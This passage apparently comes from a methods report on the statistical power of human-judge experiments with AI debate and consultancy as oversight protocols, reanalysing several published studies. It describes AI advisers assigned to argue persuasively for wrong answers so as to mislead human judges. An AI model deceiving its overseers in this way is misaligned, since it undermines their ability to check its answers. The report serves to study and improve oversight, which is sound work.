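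The arms also did not run side by side, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added AI advisers in July. The participant pool changed over those months. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced with human debates but still learning how to handle a consultant. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore come from their greater practice with debate.

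Khan and colleagues replaced the human advisers with language models and ran the arms at the same time. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations, but not for accuracy, which would have required the answer key. The 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Every judge worked with both static transcripts, which were already finished, and interactive exchanges, in which the judge could question the advisers. Debate beat consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. With about 238 judgments in each of the four arms, those p-values would correspond to gaps of roughly 11 and 7 percentage points in an ordinary test of proportions (own arithmetic).

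Combining the static and interactive versions gives judge accuracy of 88% for debate and 78% for consultancy. If all judgments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 15 points. If each of the 47 questions counted as one observation per arm, the interval would widen to between −5 and +25 (own arithmetic). Each judge made roughly the same number of judgments under each protocol, and each question was judged roughly equally often under each, so differences in judge skill and question difficulty largely cancel out, as they did in the single-turn study.

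Between four and eight people judged each question under each protocol, and in the static version they read prepared transcripts. If the honest debater quoted badly in a transcript, everyone who read it was at a disadvantage, so their judgments were not independent. The researchers traced 67% of the wrong judgments in debates partly to the honest debater's poor use of evidence. The interval that assumes independence is therefore probably too narrow. The gain would stop being significant only if the 477 judgments per arm carried no more information than about 107 independent ones (own arithmetic).

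The pilot experiments make that less of a concern. Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments on different questions, six of which compared debate with consultancy. Debate came out ahead in all six and in the main test. If the two methods were equally good, debate would come out ahead in seven out of seven independent experiments about one time in 128 (own arithmetic). The experiments were not fully independent, because the judges came from the same pool and the researchers revised their prompts and models between rounds. But a few lucky questions cannot explain a result that held on seven different sets of questions.

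### Null results with AI advisers

Michael and colleagues also ran their protocol with GPT-4 in place of the human advisers and found no clear difference. Judges were right 78% of the time after 87 AI debates and 80% of the time after 76 AI consultancies. The interval for the difference runs from −14.5 to +10.5 points, so the result is inconclusive, consistent with both no effect and a ten-point gain from debate. With a baseline of 80%, an experiment of this size would reliably detect only a rise to about 94% or more (own arithmetic).

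The researchers suggested that debate becomes more useful, and consultancy less so, as advisers become more skilled. Their evidence was that debate produced a ten-point gain with human advisers and a two-point loss with AI advisers. But a significant result in one pair of arms and a null result in the other do not show that the pairs differ. The gains differ by 12 points, with a standard error of about 8.3, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +28 points (own arithmetic). This interval includes zero, so these arms alone do not establish the suggestion, though it may be right.

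Khan and colleagues' first pilot used the same family of models, GPT-4 with a long context window, without extra optimisation for persuasiveness. Debate still did better than consultancy over 567 judgments, which makes it less likely that models of that generation were too weak. But in a separate test on 32 questions, debate accuracy was lower with less persuasive models, which is consistent with the suggestion that weak models explain the null results.

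In 2024, researchers at New York University tested debate with a wider gap in knowledge between judges and debaters, using judges who could not program. Each judge saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the code would produce. Either two language models debated the question or one acted as a consultant, and the judge could search the web. There were two pilots with five judges each. Every judge did two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions, so each pilot produced ten debates and ten consultancies.

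With ten judgments per arm, only a very large difference could have been significant. Even if judges had been right in all ten debates, the difference would have been significant on Fisher's exact test only if they had been wrong in at least five of the ten consultancies (own arithmetic). Reusing four questions across five judges reduces the information further.

The team dropped the project for another reason. On the easy questions, the models could not argue competently for wrong answers, and on the harder ones they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued. The researcher who reported the pilots did not regard them as a negative result for debate. Judges did so well with a single consultant that the consultants were evidently failing to mislead them, so the pilots could not test whether debate protects judges from persuasive, dishonest advisers. A larger sample of the same debates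 would have made the estimates more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

### What low power explains

Low power can explain the null results in the AI arms of Michael and colleagues' study, and the code pilots had too little power to detect anything but a huge effect. Low power may also have hidden a modest benefit in the two-turn study, although the arm without arguments did better there.

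Low power cannot explain the null result of the single-turn study, which was by far the largest of these experiments. Khan and colleagues found a gain about 12.7 points higher than the single-turn estimate. If all judgments were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points. Clustering would have to make the standard error two and a half times as large before chance could plausibly explain the difference (own arithmetic). Something other than sample size changed between 2022 and 2024, and a larger version of the 2022 experiment would most likely have confirmed its null result.

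### What the hidden story explains

Michael and colleagues noted that, unlike the earlier debates, theirs could continue until the judge was satisfied, let the judge question the debaters, and showed the judge the story only through quotes. They suspected that judges in 2022 had learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. Those judges spent only three seconds longer when arguments were available, which is consistent with that suspicion.

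Later results count against two of these differences, interaction and length, as the main cause. In the human experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were exactly as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could ask questions, so interaction was not necessary. Those debates were also fixed at three rounds, and when Khan and colleagues varied the length from one to six rounds with language models as judges, accuracy was highest after one or two. The two-turn study had already shown that adding a reply from each side did not make debate helpful when judges could read the story. Length may still matter for people, and an open-ended debate may discourage lying in a way that a fixed one does not. But hiding the story from judges is the feature that distinguishes both successful experiments from both null results.

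Hiding the story matters because it makes the judge depend on the advisers. In the single-turn study, judges with quotes and arguments were about 3 points more accurate than judges with the story alone. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where unaided judges had no story to search, the corresponding gain was 28 points. The 60% accuracy for those unaided judges came from a separate experiment, with 480 judgments on 24 other questions, but a difference in question difficulty is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

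Khan and colleagues also tested debate without hidden information, using language models as judges. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, debate did worse than simpler ways of prompting the model on nine of ten public benchmarks. Debates between GPT-4 advisers also didn't help Claude 2, a weaker judge. The researchers argued that a judge with relevant knowledge can answer from that knowledge and ignore the debate. The judges in 2022 were in a similar position, since they could look for the answer themselves.

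Unfamiliar subject matter may create the same dependence, since people's answers also improved after a debate in the later study by Carro and colleagues. The 2022 results therefore suggest that debate adds little when judges have an easier way to find the answer, not that it helps only with secret documents.

The studies also differed in more than whether the story was hidden. The judges were crowdworkers and freelancers in 2022, mostly competitive debaters in 2023, and people with five weeks of practice in 2024. The advisers went from freelance writers to debaters to language models, and the researchers tightened the selection of questions. None of these experiments varied access to the story while holding everything else constant, so the case that hiding the story changed the results rests on comparisons between studies.

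### What the comparison condition explains

The 2022 studies and the later ones used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add for a judge who already has the best quotes from both sides. Their comparison arm contained much of what makes a debate useful, because the writers arguing for each answer supplied the quotes. Those quotes raised accuracy by about 6 points over the story alone (own arithmetic). Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues instead compared a debate, quotes included, with an adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time.

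Consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant deceives well. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments that Khan and colleagues examined, the judge had failed to draw out key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A judge given quotes from both sides would not have this problem, even without a debate. Debate could therefore beat consultancy by ten points and still be no better than quotes alone.

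The best evidence for this reading is a less prominent result from Khan and colleagues, who found in the same project that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Using language models as judges and hiding the story from them, they compared debates made only of quotes with debates that also included arguments. Judges were much more accurate with quotes only, because free text made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead them. The single-turn study found the same pattern, with accuracy falling by about 3 points when arguments were added to quotes.

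| Comparison | Judges could search the story | Judges could not see the story |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes and arguments against no help | +3 points | +28 points, on different questions |
| Quotes and arguments against quotes alone | −3 points | Worse with arguments, for language-model judges |
| Debate against consultancy | Not tested | +10 points, in two studies |

In the table, the sign of the result depends more on what debate is compared with (the rows) than on whether the story is hidden (the columns). Hiding the story greatly increases the benefit of having any help, but arguments do not beat quotes alone in either column. Much of the apparent reversal therefore comes from a change in what the researchers compared debate with. However, the result for quotes alone with a hidden story comes from model judges, and people might handle arguments better. In the same project, human judges were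 more accurate than model judges under every protocol.

The AI advisers' failure to lie convincingly also helps to explain the null results, because it made consultancy harder for debate to beat. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest AI consultants gave themselves away, which kept overall accuracy with consultancy at 80% and left debate little to improve on. Human consultants lied more convincingly, and accuracy with them was only 74%, which left debate more room to help. The non-programmers in the code pilots also benefited from advisers who lied badly.

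The missing arm is a group who cannot see the story and receive quotes from both sides but no arguments. If they did as well as the judges of full debates, the benefit would come from having two opposed parties select the evidence, and developers could drop the arguments. If they did worse, the arguments would be helping the judges.

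## Choosing an effect size and computing the sample

A team that wanted to add the missing arm would first have to decide how many judges to recruit. It could do this with a power analysis before collecting any data. The team would name the primary comparison, choose the smallest effect of interest and a statistical test, compute the sample size, and then adjust it for clustering and dropout. In their beginners' tutorial *Power to the People*, Bartlett and Charles note that few studies justify their sample size with a power analysis, and that those that do often don't explain their choice of effect size.

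### From a research question to a number of judges

A hypothetical study compares debate with consultancy on scientific subjects that the judges have never studied. Each judge makes one judgment, and accuracy under consultancy should be about 50%.

The primary comparison is the one on which the researchers will base their conclusion. Here it is accuracy after a debate minus accuracy after a consultancy, with different people in each arm. The hypothesis "debate improves accuracy" is too vague, because it could also mean that judges are more accurate after a debate than before it. If a study has several primary comparisons, *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, recommends calculating the sample size for each and using the largest.

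Researchers can set the smallest effect of interest by working out how large a gain in accuracy would cover its extra cost. Suppose, using invented prices, that a debate costs £2 more than a consultancy in judges' time, and each wrong judgment costs a developer £20 to find and correct later. Debate then pays for itself if it prevents at least one error in every ten judgments, a gain of 10 percentage points. If a wrong judgment cost £200, a gain of 1 point would be enough, but by my calculation detecting it would take about 39,000 judgments per arm. Researchers who cannot afford the sample their threshold requires can calculate which effects they could detect, then decide whether the study is worth running.

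The choice of test depends on the study design. A test of two proportions is enough when each judge makes one judgment in one arm, but researchers need a test for paired answers when the same people answer before and after a debate. For more complicated designs, they can estimate power by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial datasets in which the assumed effect is real and run the planned test on each one. The estimated power is the fraction of datasets that give a significant result.

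By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% takes 385 judgments per arm at 80% power and 515 at 90%. *Sample Size Justification* argues that the 80% convention lacks a solid justification and that researchers should weigh the consequences of missing an effect against the cost of collecting more data. It also recommends planning for the possibility that the method has no effect. At 80% power, an equivalence test with a 10-point margin takes about 428 judgments per arm when both accuracies are 50%, so a study meant to be informative whether or not the method works should collect 428 per arm (own arithmetic).

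That figure assumes independent judgments, so researchers have to increase it if the same judges or questions appear more than once. They also have to allow for people who drop out or fail attention checks. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 participants and kept 507, losing about 26.5%. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study of how people rely on AI advice, needed at least 230 participants, recruited 324 and kept 234.

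The number of people to recruit should be the number of usable judges needed divided by the share of recruits who remain. At the 26.5% loss rate in Carro and colleagues' study, getting 428 usable judges per arm requires recruiting about 583. Adding 26.5% to 428 instead would give 541 recruits, of whom about 398 would remain (own arithmetic).

### Why "medium" effects and pilot studies mislead

Many researchers replace the second step with a convention. Power-analysis software often requires a standardised effect size, and the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed rough labels for these sizes. One such effect size, f, is the standard deviation of the arms' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. With two arms of equal size, f is half the difference between the arms' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

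A single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 50 points when accuracy is 50%. A "medium" effect of f = 0.25 is therefore a difference of 2 × 0.25 × 50 = 25 points. The table gives the differences for "small", "medium" and "large" effects when the accuracies of the two arms are equally far above and below 50% (own arithmetic).

| Label | f | Difference in accuracy | Judgments per arm for 80% power |
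|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 10 points | 389 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 25 points | 59 |
| Large | 0.40 | 40 points | 21 |

The ten-point gains that debate researchers have found, and would consider valuable, are "small" by Cohen's benchmarks. A team that plans for a "medium" effect because it sounds moderate will recruit less than a sixth of the judges it needs to detect gains of this size. *Sample Size Justification* notes that Cohen expected many effects in personality, social and clinical psychology to be small.

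Studies of people working with AI commonly use conventional effect sizes. *To Err Is AI!* and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used f = 0.25 as the "default". *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) planned for a medium effect on a different scale, w = 0.3, which would be a difference of 30 percentage points between two arms near 50%. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) called f = 0.2 small, although it would be a difference of 20 points between two such arms (own arithmetic).

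The labels also change meaning with the number of judgments per person. Participants in *Knowing About Knowing* made 16 decisions each, and a person's average over 16 decisions varies much less than a single decision. If everyone were equally skilled and right half the time, the standard deviation of these averages would be 12.5 points, and f = 0.25 would mean a difference of about 6 points, compared with 25 for a single decision (own arithmetic). Real participants differ in skill, so the true standard deviation and difference would be somewhat higher. Researchers can avoid the problem by stating the target in percentage points, as Recchia and colleagues did.

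Exaggerated pilot estimates lead to follow-ups that are too small, even if researchers report every pilot honestly. If debate truly raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, a pilot with 25 judgments per arm will usually find a gain between −17 and +37 points. If it finds 25 points, the team will plan a follow-up with about 55 judgments per arm, which even a small team can run. A 5-point result would call for about 1,560, and the team will probably drop the idea (own arithmetic). The studies that go ahead are therefore mostly those whose pilots overestimated the gain.

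Published effect sizes also tend to be too large, because significant findings are easier to publish. *Sample Size Justification* gives the example of a three-group study that reported F(2, 42) = 4.5. The uncorrected result suggests 17 participants per group for a follow-up, while a method that corrects for publication bias suggests 73.

A simpler precaution, called safeguard power, is to plan for the lower end of a 60% confidence interval around the published estimate. In Michael and colleagues' human experiments, debate and consultancy differed by 10.5 points. Planning for that difference would require about 233 judgments per arm, while planning for the lower end of the 60% interval, about 6 points, would require about 780 (own arithmetic). This approach is more cautious but, unlike a threshold based on what a gain is worth, it still depends on one noisy study.

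### A study with five arms and 507 judges

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent human debate experiment with a published power analysis of this kind, and it illustrates most of these points.

Each participant first chose between two general statements about a topic such as supersonic aircraft, one true and one false. The researchers called people who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Participants then chose between two more specific statements, for example about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and rated their confidence. After a debate or a consultancy, they answered again.

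The study had five arms. One used consultancy and one used debate. In a third, judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. In the last two, judges read a debate, answered the question, and then discussed it, with other people in one arm and with two language models in the other.

The researchers used the power-analysis program G\*Power to plan for the effect they considered most demanding, an interaction between the protocol and the judge's general belief. Such an interaction exists if the advantage of grounded over erroneous judges is larger under some protocols than others. With f = 0.25, a significance level of 0.05 and 80% power, they needed at least 200 participants, or 20 in each of the ten combinations of protocol and belief.

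Carro and colleagues gave enough detail to reproduce this figure but no reason to expect a medium effect. For accuracies near 50%, an interaction with f = 0.25 means that the gap between grounded and erroneous judges varies across protocols with a standard deviation of about 25 points. After the three protocols without discussion, the observed gaps were 24, 26 and 23 points (own arithmetic). The paper reports no test of the interaction, and its sample would have been far too small to detect variation this slight.

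Detecting an interaction of realistic size takes many judges. Suppose a study has two protocols and two equal groups of judges, and debate helps one group by 10 points more than the other. Detecting that difference takes about 3,140 judges, four times the roughly 785 needed to detect an overall benefit of 10 points (own arithmetic). Each group's gain is estimated from half the judges, which doubles the variance, and subtracting one gain from the other doubles it again.

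The calculation is also of little use for comparing one protocol with another, which matters most to anyone choosing an oversight method. With 200 participants, each protocol would have had 40, and two arms of 40 can reliably detect only a difference of about 31 points (own arithmetic). The researchers collected more than their minimum, as the table shows. Accuracies are for each judge's answers before and after the debate or consultancy, and before any discussion. This report calculated the last two counts from the published percentages, and the five arms add up to 493 judges, fewer than the stated 507.

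| Arm | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on another aspect | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The headline result, a gain of 16 points, comes from the second arm. Judges in the last two arms had followed the same procedure up to this stage, answering a question, reading a debate about it and answering again, but they gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three arms, 324 judges went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (own arithmetic). A team planning a follow-up should therefore not expect the 16 points of the most successful arm.

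### One significant change and one non-significant change

Carro and colleagues concluded that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not". The tests behind this conclusion, in appendix C.3 of their paper, each cover a single arm. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the people who changed their answer and checks whether the changes split evenly between the two directions. After a debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way, which is a significant difference. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, which is not significant (own arithmetic from the published percentages).

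These results show that judges improved after reading debates, and that the study did not detect a change after consultancies. They do not show that debate is better than consultancy. Bland and Altman (2011) explained why in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*. If two treatments are equally effective and the before-and-after test in each group has power P, exactly one of the two tests will be significant with probability 2P(1 − P). At 50% power, this happens in half of such trials.

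Bland and Altman confirmed the formula by simulation. They generated 10,000 trials with 30 patients per group and gave both groups the same average improvement, which the test within each group had a 75% chance of detecting. In 37.1% of the trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's was not. A direct comparison of the groups, adjusted for starting values, was significant in 4.6% of the trials, close to the expected 5%.

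In a trial of an "anti-ageing" cream, the improvement was significant with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with the placebo (p = 0.11). The press reported that the cream was proven to work, although the difference between the two groups was not significant.

The problem also arises far from the 0.05 threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a blog post, compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which they would dismiss. The first estimate lies 2.81 standard errors from zero and the second 1.28, a difference of only 1.53 standard errors. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as that of either estimate. The difference is then about 1.08 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.28 (own arithmetic).

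### Debate and consultancy compared directly

The direct comparison uses the judges' answers after each protocol. Among the 92 judges who read a debate, 53 were right, compared with 39 of the 80 who questioned a consultant. The difference is 8.9 percentage points (standard error 7.6, 95% interval about −6 to +24, p ≈ 0.24). With a threshold of 10 points, the conclusion is "cannot tell" (own arithmetic).

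The comparison's minimum detectable effect is about 21 points. If debate truly raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, arms of this size would show a significant difference only about 26% of the time. Including the 232 judges who read a debate before a discussion changes the estimate to 9.9 points, with an interval from −2 to +22. The interval barely shrinks because the consultancy arm still had only 80 judges (own arithmetic).

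In their published methods, Carro and colleagues mention Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, for comparing protocols. For judges working alone, they report its result only for the two kinds of debate, whose accuracies differed by 0.8 points (interval −15.0 to +13.3). They took this as a sign that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. But the interval is also consistent with losing most of the benefit, so this null result is as inconclusive as the comparison with consultancy.

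A defender of the original conclusion could object that comparing final answers ignores where the judges started. The debate arm began about 10 points behind the consultancy arm and finished about 9 points ahead, so it gained 18.8 points more. The 95% interval for that difference is about +2 to +36, with p = 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests (own arithmetic).

But the debate arm's low initial accuracy may have been due to chance. In the consultancy arm, 60% of people were grounded, compared with 51% in the debate arm, and the paper describes random assignment to subtopics but not to protocols. Subtracting initial accuracy assumes that the whole deficit would have persisted without the debate. If part of it was due to chance, the subtraction overstates debate's effect by including a recovery that would have happened anyway. Bland and Altman recommend comparing the final answers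 while adjusting for the initial ones, which makes a smaller correction.

A simple way to do this is to compare judges who gave the same initial answer. Of those who began with the right answer, 34 of 38 kept it after a debate, but only 23 of 41 did after a consultancy. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 corrected it after a debate and 16 of 39 after a consultancy, a slightly higher share. Averaging the two comparisons gives debate an advantage of about 12 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to +26 (own arithmetic).

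The split suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy, if it is real, comes from helping judges stick with correct answers. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can talk a judge out of the right one, but in a debate the other debater can object. The groups are small and the analysis was unplanned, so this explanation is better treated as a hypothesis for the next study than as a finding.

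### The price of testing many hypotheses

With ten independent tests of useless methods, each at a significance level of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% (own arithmetic). Researchers who test many hypotheses therefore often apply a correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of ten tests needs a p-value of 0.005 or less.

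Carro and colleagues used Holm's refinement of the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Any result that is significant after a Bonferroni correction is also significant after Holm's, and others may be too. For the 23 judges who changed their answers after a debate, McNemar's test gives a p-value of roughly 0.003, which the correction raised to 0.028. In the arm whose judges went on to discuss the question with other people, an ordinary McNemar test of the 11-point gain gives about 0.013, but the corrected value, from a version of the test that allows for shared discussion rooms, was 0.118. The uncorrected values are this report's own calculations.

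A stricter significance level requires a larger sample because the observed difference must be more standard errors from zero. For ten comparisons, the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 2.81. Adding the 0.84 for 80% power and squaring gives 13.3 instead of 7.85, so the required sample is about 1.7 times as large. The table applies this to an improvement from 60% to 70% (own arithmetic).

| Comparisons | Level for each test | Judgments per arm | Relative to one comparison |
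|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 353 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 428 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 471 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 526 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 599 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 672 | 1.9 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the required sample size slowly after the first few. A study that tests ten hypotheses needs only about 12% more judgments per arm to test twenty. But each comparison that needs a new arm also needs a full set of judges, which usually adds more to the total sample than the correction does.

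Researchers who correct for multiple tests have to use the corrected significance level when they plan the study. *Knowing About Knowing* divided 0.05 by its four hypotheses to get a level of 0.0125, which required 244 participants. *To Err Is AI!* did the same with three hypotheses. Carro and colleagues planned for a level of 0.05 and corrected their p-values afterwards, so their calculation overstated the power of the tests they ran. A study with 353 judgments per arm has 80% power to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in a single test. After a correction for ten tests, its power falls to about 50% (own arithmetic).

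The simplest way to avoid the penalty is to name one primary comparison before collecting data and test it at 0.05. The researchers can still report the other comparisons as exploratory, with confidence intervals. If they chose the primary comparison after seeing the data, they could pick whichever of the ten tests came out best, and the false-positive rate would be as high as if they had made no correction.

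Dropping arms reduces the required sample even more. If Carro and colleagues had assigned all 507 judges to either debate or consultancy, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 12 percentage points instead of 21. The chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would have been about 62%, or 30% if they had also corrected for ten comparisons (own arithmetic).

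## Judges and questions as separate sources of noise

Carro and colleagues had each judge follow a single debate or consultancy, so the judgments were nearly independent, as the sample-size formula assumes. Most oversight experiments ask each judge many questions and put each question to several judges. These judgments are clustered by judge and by question, so the number of judges and the number of questions both limit what a study can detect, however many judgments it collects.

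### Clustering by judge

Suppose that judges' true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of judges would be right between 50% and 70% of the time in the long run. A study with ten judges per arm and 40 questions per judge collects 400 judgments per arm, but from only ten people. If the debate arm gets the more skilled judges, debate will look better than it is, and asking the same judges more questions won't correct the imbalance. Even with unlimited questions, differences in skill would give the gap between the arms a standard error of 4.5 points (own arithmetic).

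The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that comes from differences between judges. At 60% accuracy, a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.24, of which differences in skill contribute 0.01, so the correlation is about 0.04. Even a correlation this small matters when each judge makes many judgments, because clustering multiplies the variance of an arm's accuracy by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation, where m is the number of judgments per judge. With 40 judgments each, the factor is about 2.6, so 400 judgments are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. With five judgments each, they would be equivalent to about 340 (own arithmetic).

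### Questions are a sample too

Questions also vary in difficulty and in how much a protocol helps judges answer them. Differences in difficulty cancel out of the comparison if both arms use the same questions, but differences in the gain from the protocol do not. In a debate, a quotation from the opposing debater may be enough to expose one false answer, while on another question the evidence is unclear and a second adviser only adds confusion. A study that happens to draw many questions of the first kind will overstate how much debate helps on a new set of questions. Recruiting more judges for the same questions gives a more precise estimate of the gain on those questions, but no more information about the gain on others.

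In 1973, Clark criticised language researchers for testing a handful of words and drawing conclusions about the language, as if another handful would have given the same result. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) built on that criticism and their own earlier work to derive a statistical model and a power formula for each way of combining people, stimuli and conditions. They warned that analyses which average over the stimuli or ignore them produce far too many false positives, and suggested that this explains many failed replications in psychology. Psychologists also tend to use few stimuli. In the research the paper cites on judging deception, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

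*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original. If a team repeats a debate experiment with new judges but the original questions, the results can still depend on the peculiarities of those questions.

Not everyone accepts that adding questions is the remedy. The statistics blog Data Colada objects that this literature has concentrated on generalising to other stimuli and paid little attention to how researchers should choose them. It argues that researchers should choose stimuli so that any effect arises for the hypothesised reason. The pilots with non-programmers illustrate the objection. The AI advisers could not argue competently for wrong answers on easy code questions, so adding two hundred more such questions would have given a precise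 measurement of the wrong thing. Even so, a developer who wants to use debate on new questions needs results that generalise beyond the tested ones, and must therefore treat the tested questions as a sample.

### The variance in three terms

If each judge works in one arm and both arms use the same questions, the variance of the difference in accuracy is the sum of three terms:

variance = 2σ²_judge / J + 2σ²_question / Q + 2σ²_residual / N

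J is the number of judges per arm, Q the number of questions and N the number of judgments per arm. Each term contains a 2 because both arms contribute noise. The standard deviation σ_judge measures how much judges differ in skill, and σ_residual measures the random variation left in a single judgment once the judge and the question are known.

The middle one, σ_question, measures the interaction between question and protocol. In each arm, every question is easier or harder than its general difficulty predicts, and σ_question is the standard deviation of these differences. If the differences are independent in the two arms and σ_question is 15 points, the gain from debate varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 21 points. With an average gain of 10 points, debate would do harm on about a third of the questions (own arithmetic).

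The table applies the formula to 400 judgments per arm, with assumed standard deviations of 10 points for judges, 15 for questions and 45 for the residual. The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors, as before (own arithmetic throughout).

| Judges per arm | Questions | Judge term | Question term | Residual term | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Power for a 10-point gain |
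|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 18 | 34% |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 10.1 | 7.8 | 22 | 25% |
| 40 | 200 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 12 | 67% |
| 400 independent judgments | | | | | 3.4 | under 10 | 83% |

In the first two designs, every judge in an arm answers every question. In the third, each judge answers ten of the 200 questions, and two judges per arm answer each question. All three designs collect 400 judgments per arm, so a researcher who ignored clustering would conclude that each could detect a ten-point gain. The 400 judgments give the same standard error as about 114 independent ones in the first design, 78 in the second and 270 in the third (own arithmetic).

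The first two minimum detectable effects are slightly too small, because a study with ten judges or ten questions estimates the variance from few units and so needs a multiplier above 2.80. With the small-sample adjustment that Judd and colleagues use, the first design can detect an effect of about 19 points and the second about 24 (own arithmetic).

Adding judges helps only until the question term dominates. With ten questions and unlimited judges, the minimum detectable effect would still be about 19 points, and a true gain of ten points would reach significance at most a third of the time (own arithmetic). Judd and colleagues show the same ceiling for experiments in which each stimulus appears in only one condition. With eight stimuli that account for 30% of the variance, the power to detect a "medium" effect levels off at about 20%, even with thousands of participants (own arithmetic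 from their formula). Carro and colleagues' study could face this limit too, since its questions came from only ten topics. The severity depends on how similar the questions within each topic are.

Even if each judge can answer only ten questions, different judges can answer different ones. Judd and colleagues show that, for the same number of responses per person, giving every participant different stimuli is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. When writing that many questions isn't feasible, they suggest splitting the experiment into blocks, each with its own participants and stimuli. Four blocks, each with ten judges per arm and ten questions, would use 40 questions and could detect a gain as small as about 14 points, compared with 22 if all 40 judges per arm answered the same ten questions (own arithmetic).

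When each arm uses different questions, by contrast, differences in general difficulty add noise to the comparison. If difficulty had a standard deviation of 12 points, the minimum detectable effect of the ten-question design would rise from about 22 points to about 26 (own arithmetic).

Ignoring the question term also raises the false positive rate. Take the design with 40 judges per arm on ten questions, and suppose debate has no average benefit. A common analysis computes each judge's accuracy and compares the two groups of judges with a t-test. That test allows for differences in skill between judges, but it would give a standard error of about 3.9 points when the true value is 7.8. About a third of such studies would report a significant difference, instead of the intended 5% (own arithmetic). The significant result would be correct in a narrow sense, because the arms do differ on those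 ten questions.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the protocol and the noise from judges and questions at the same time. It treats the protocol as a fixed effect, a specific quantity that researchers want to know. It treats judges and questions as random effects, meaning draws from larger populations, and estimates how much each population varies.

For right-or-wrong answers, the usual version is a logistic model, in which the log-odds of a correct judgment are the sum of five parts:

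- the average across both arms;
- the effect of the protocol;
- the judge's skill;
- the question's difficulty;
- the extra help or harm that the protocol brings on that question.

The data file needs one row per judgment, not one row per judge. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is `correct ~ protocol + (1 | judge) + (protocol | question)`. The term `(1 | judge)` lets skill vary between judges, and `(protocol | question)` lets both difficulty and the effect of the protocol vary between questions. Judd and colleagues code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so the difficulty term describes each question's average difficulty across both conditions. If a researcher codes them as 0 and 1, the term describes difficulty only in the condition coded 0, so its size has a different meaning.

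The second bracket is easy to get wrong. Writing `(1 | question)` allows only for differences in difficulty, which cancel when both arms use the same questions. It leaves out the variation in the treatment effect between questions that inflates the standard error. Judd and colleagues also found published analyses that treated stimuli as if each participant had seen a different set, when everyone saw the same ones. Such a model ignores the differences between stimuli and risks the same false positives as averaging over them.

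With few questions, the software may fail to fit the full model. Judd and colleagues accept dropping terms for complicated interactions that there is little reason to expect. In an oversight study, this does not justify dropping the term for how the protocol's effect varies between questions, because there are obvious reasons for debate to help more on some questions than on others. If a study has too few questions to estimate that variation, it also has too few to generalise its results to other questions.

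### Finding power by simulation

The three-term formula covers tidy designs. Real studies have judges who quit halfway, questions that get five judgments in one arm and two in the other, and answers that are right or wrong instead of varying smoothly. Simulation handles all of this. For a planned study with 40 judges per arm and 200 questions, in which debate is supposed to raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, it goes as follows:

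1. Draw a skill for each of the 80 judges from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points.
2. Draw two departures for each question, one for each arm, with a standard deviation of 15 points.
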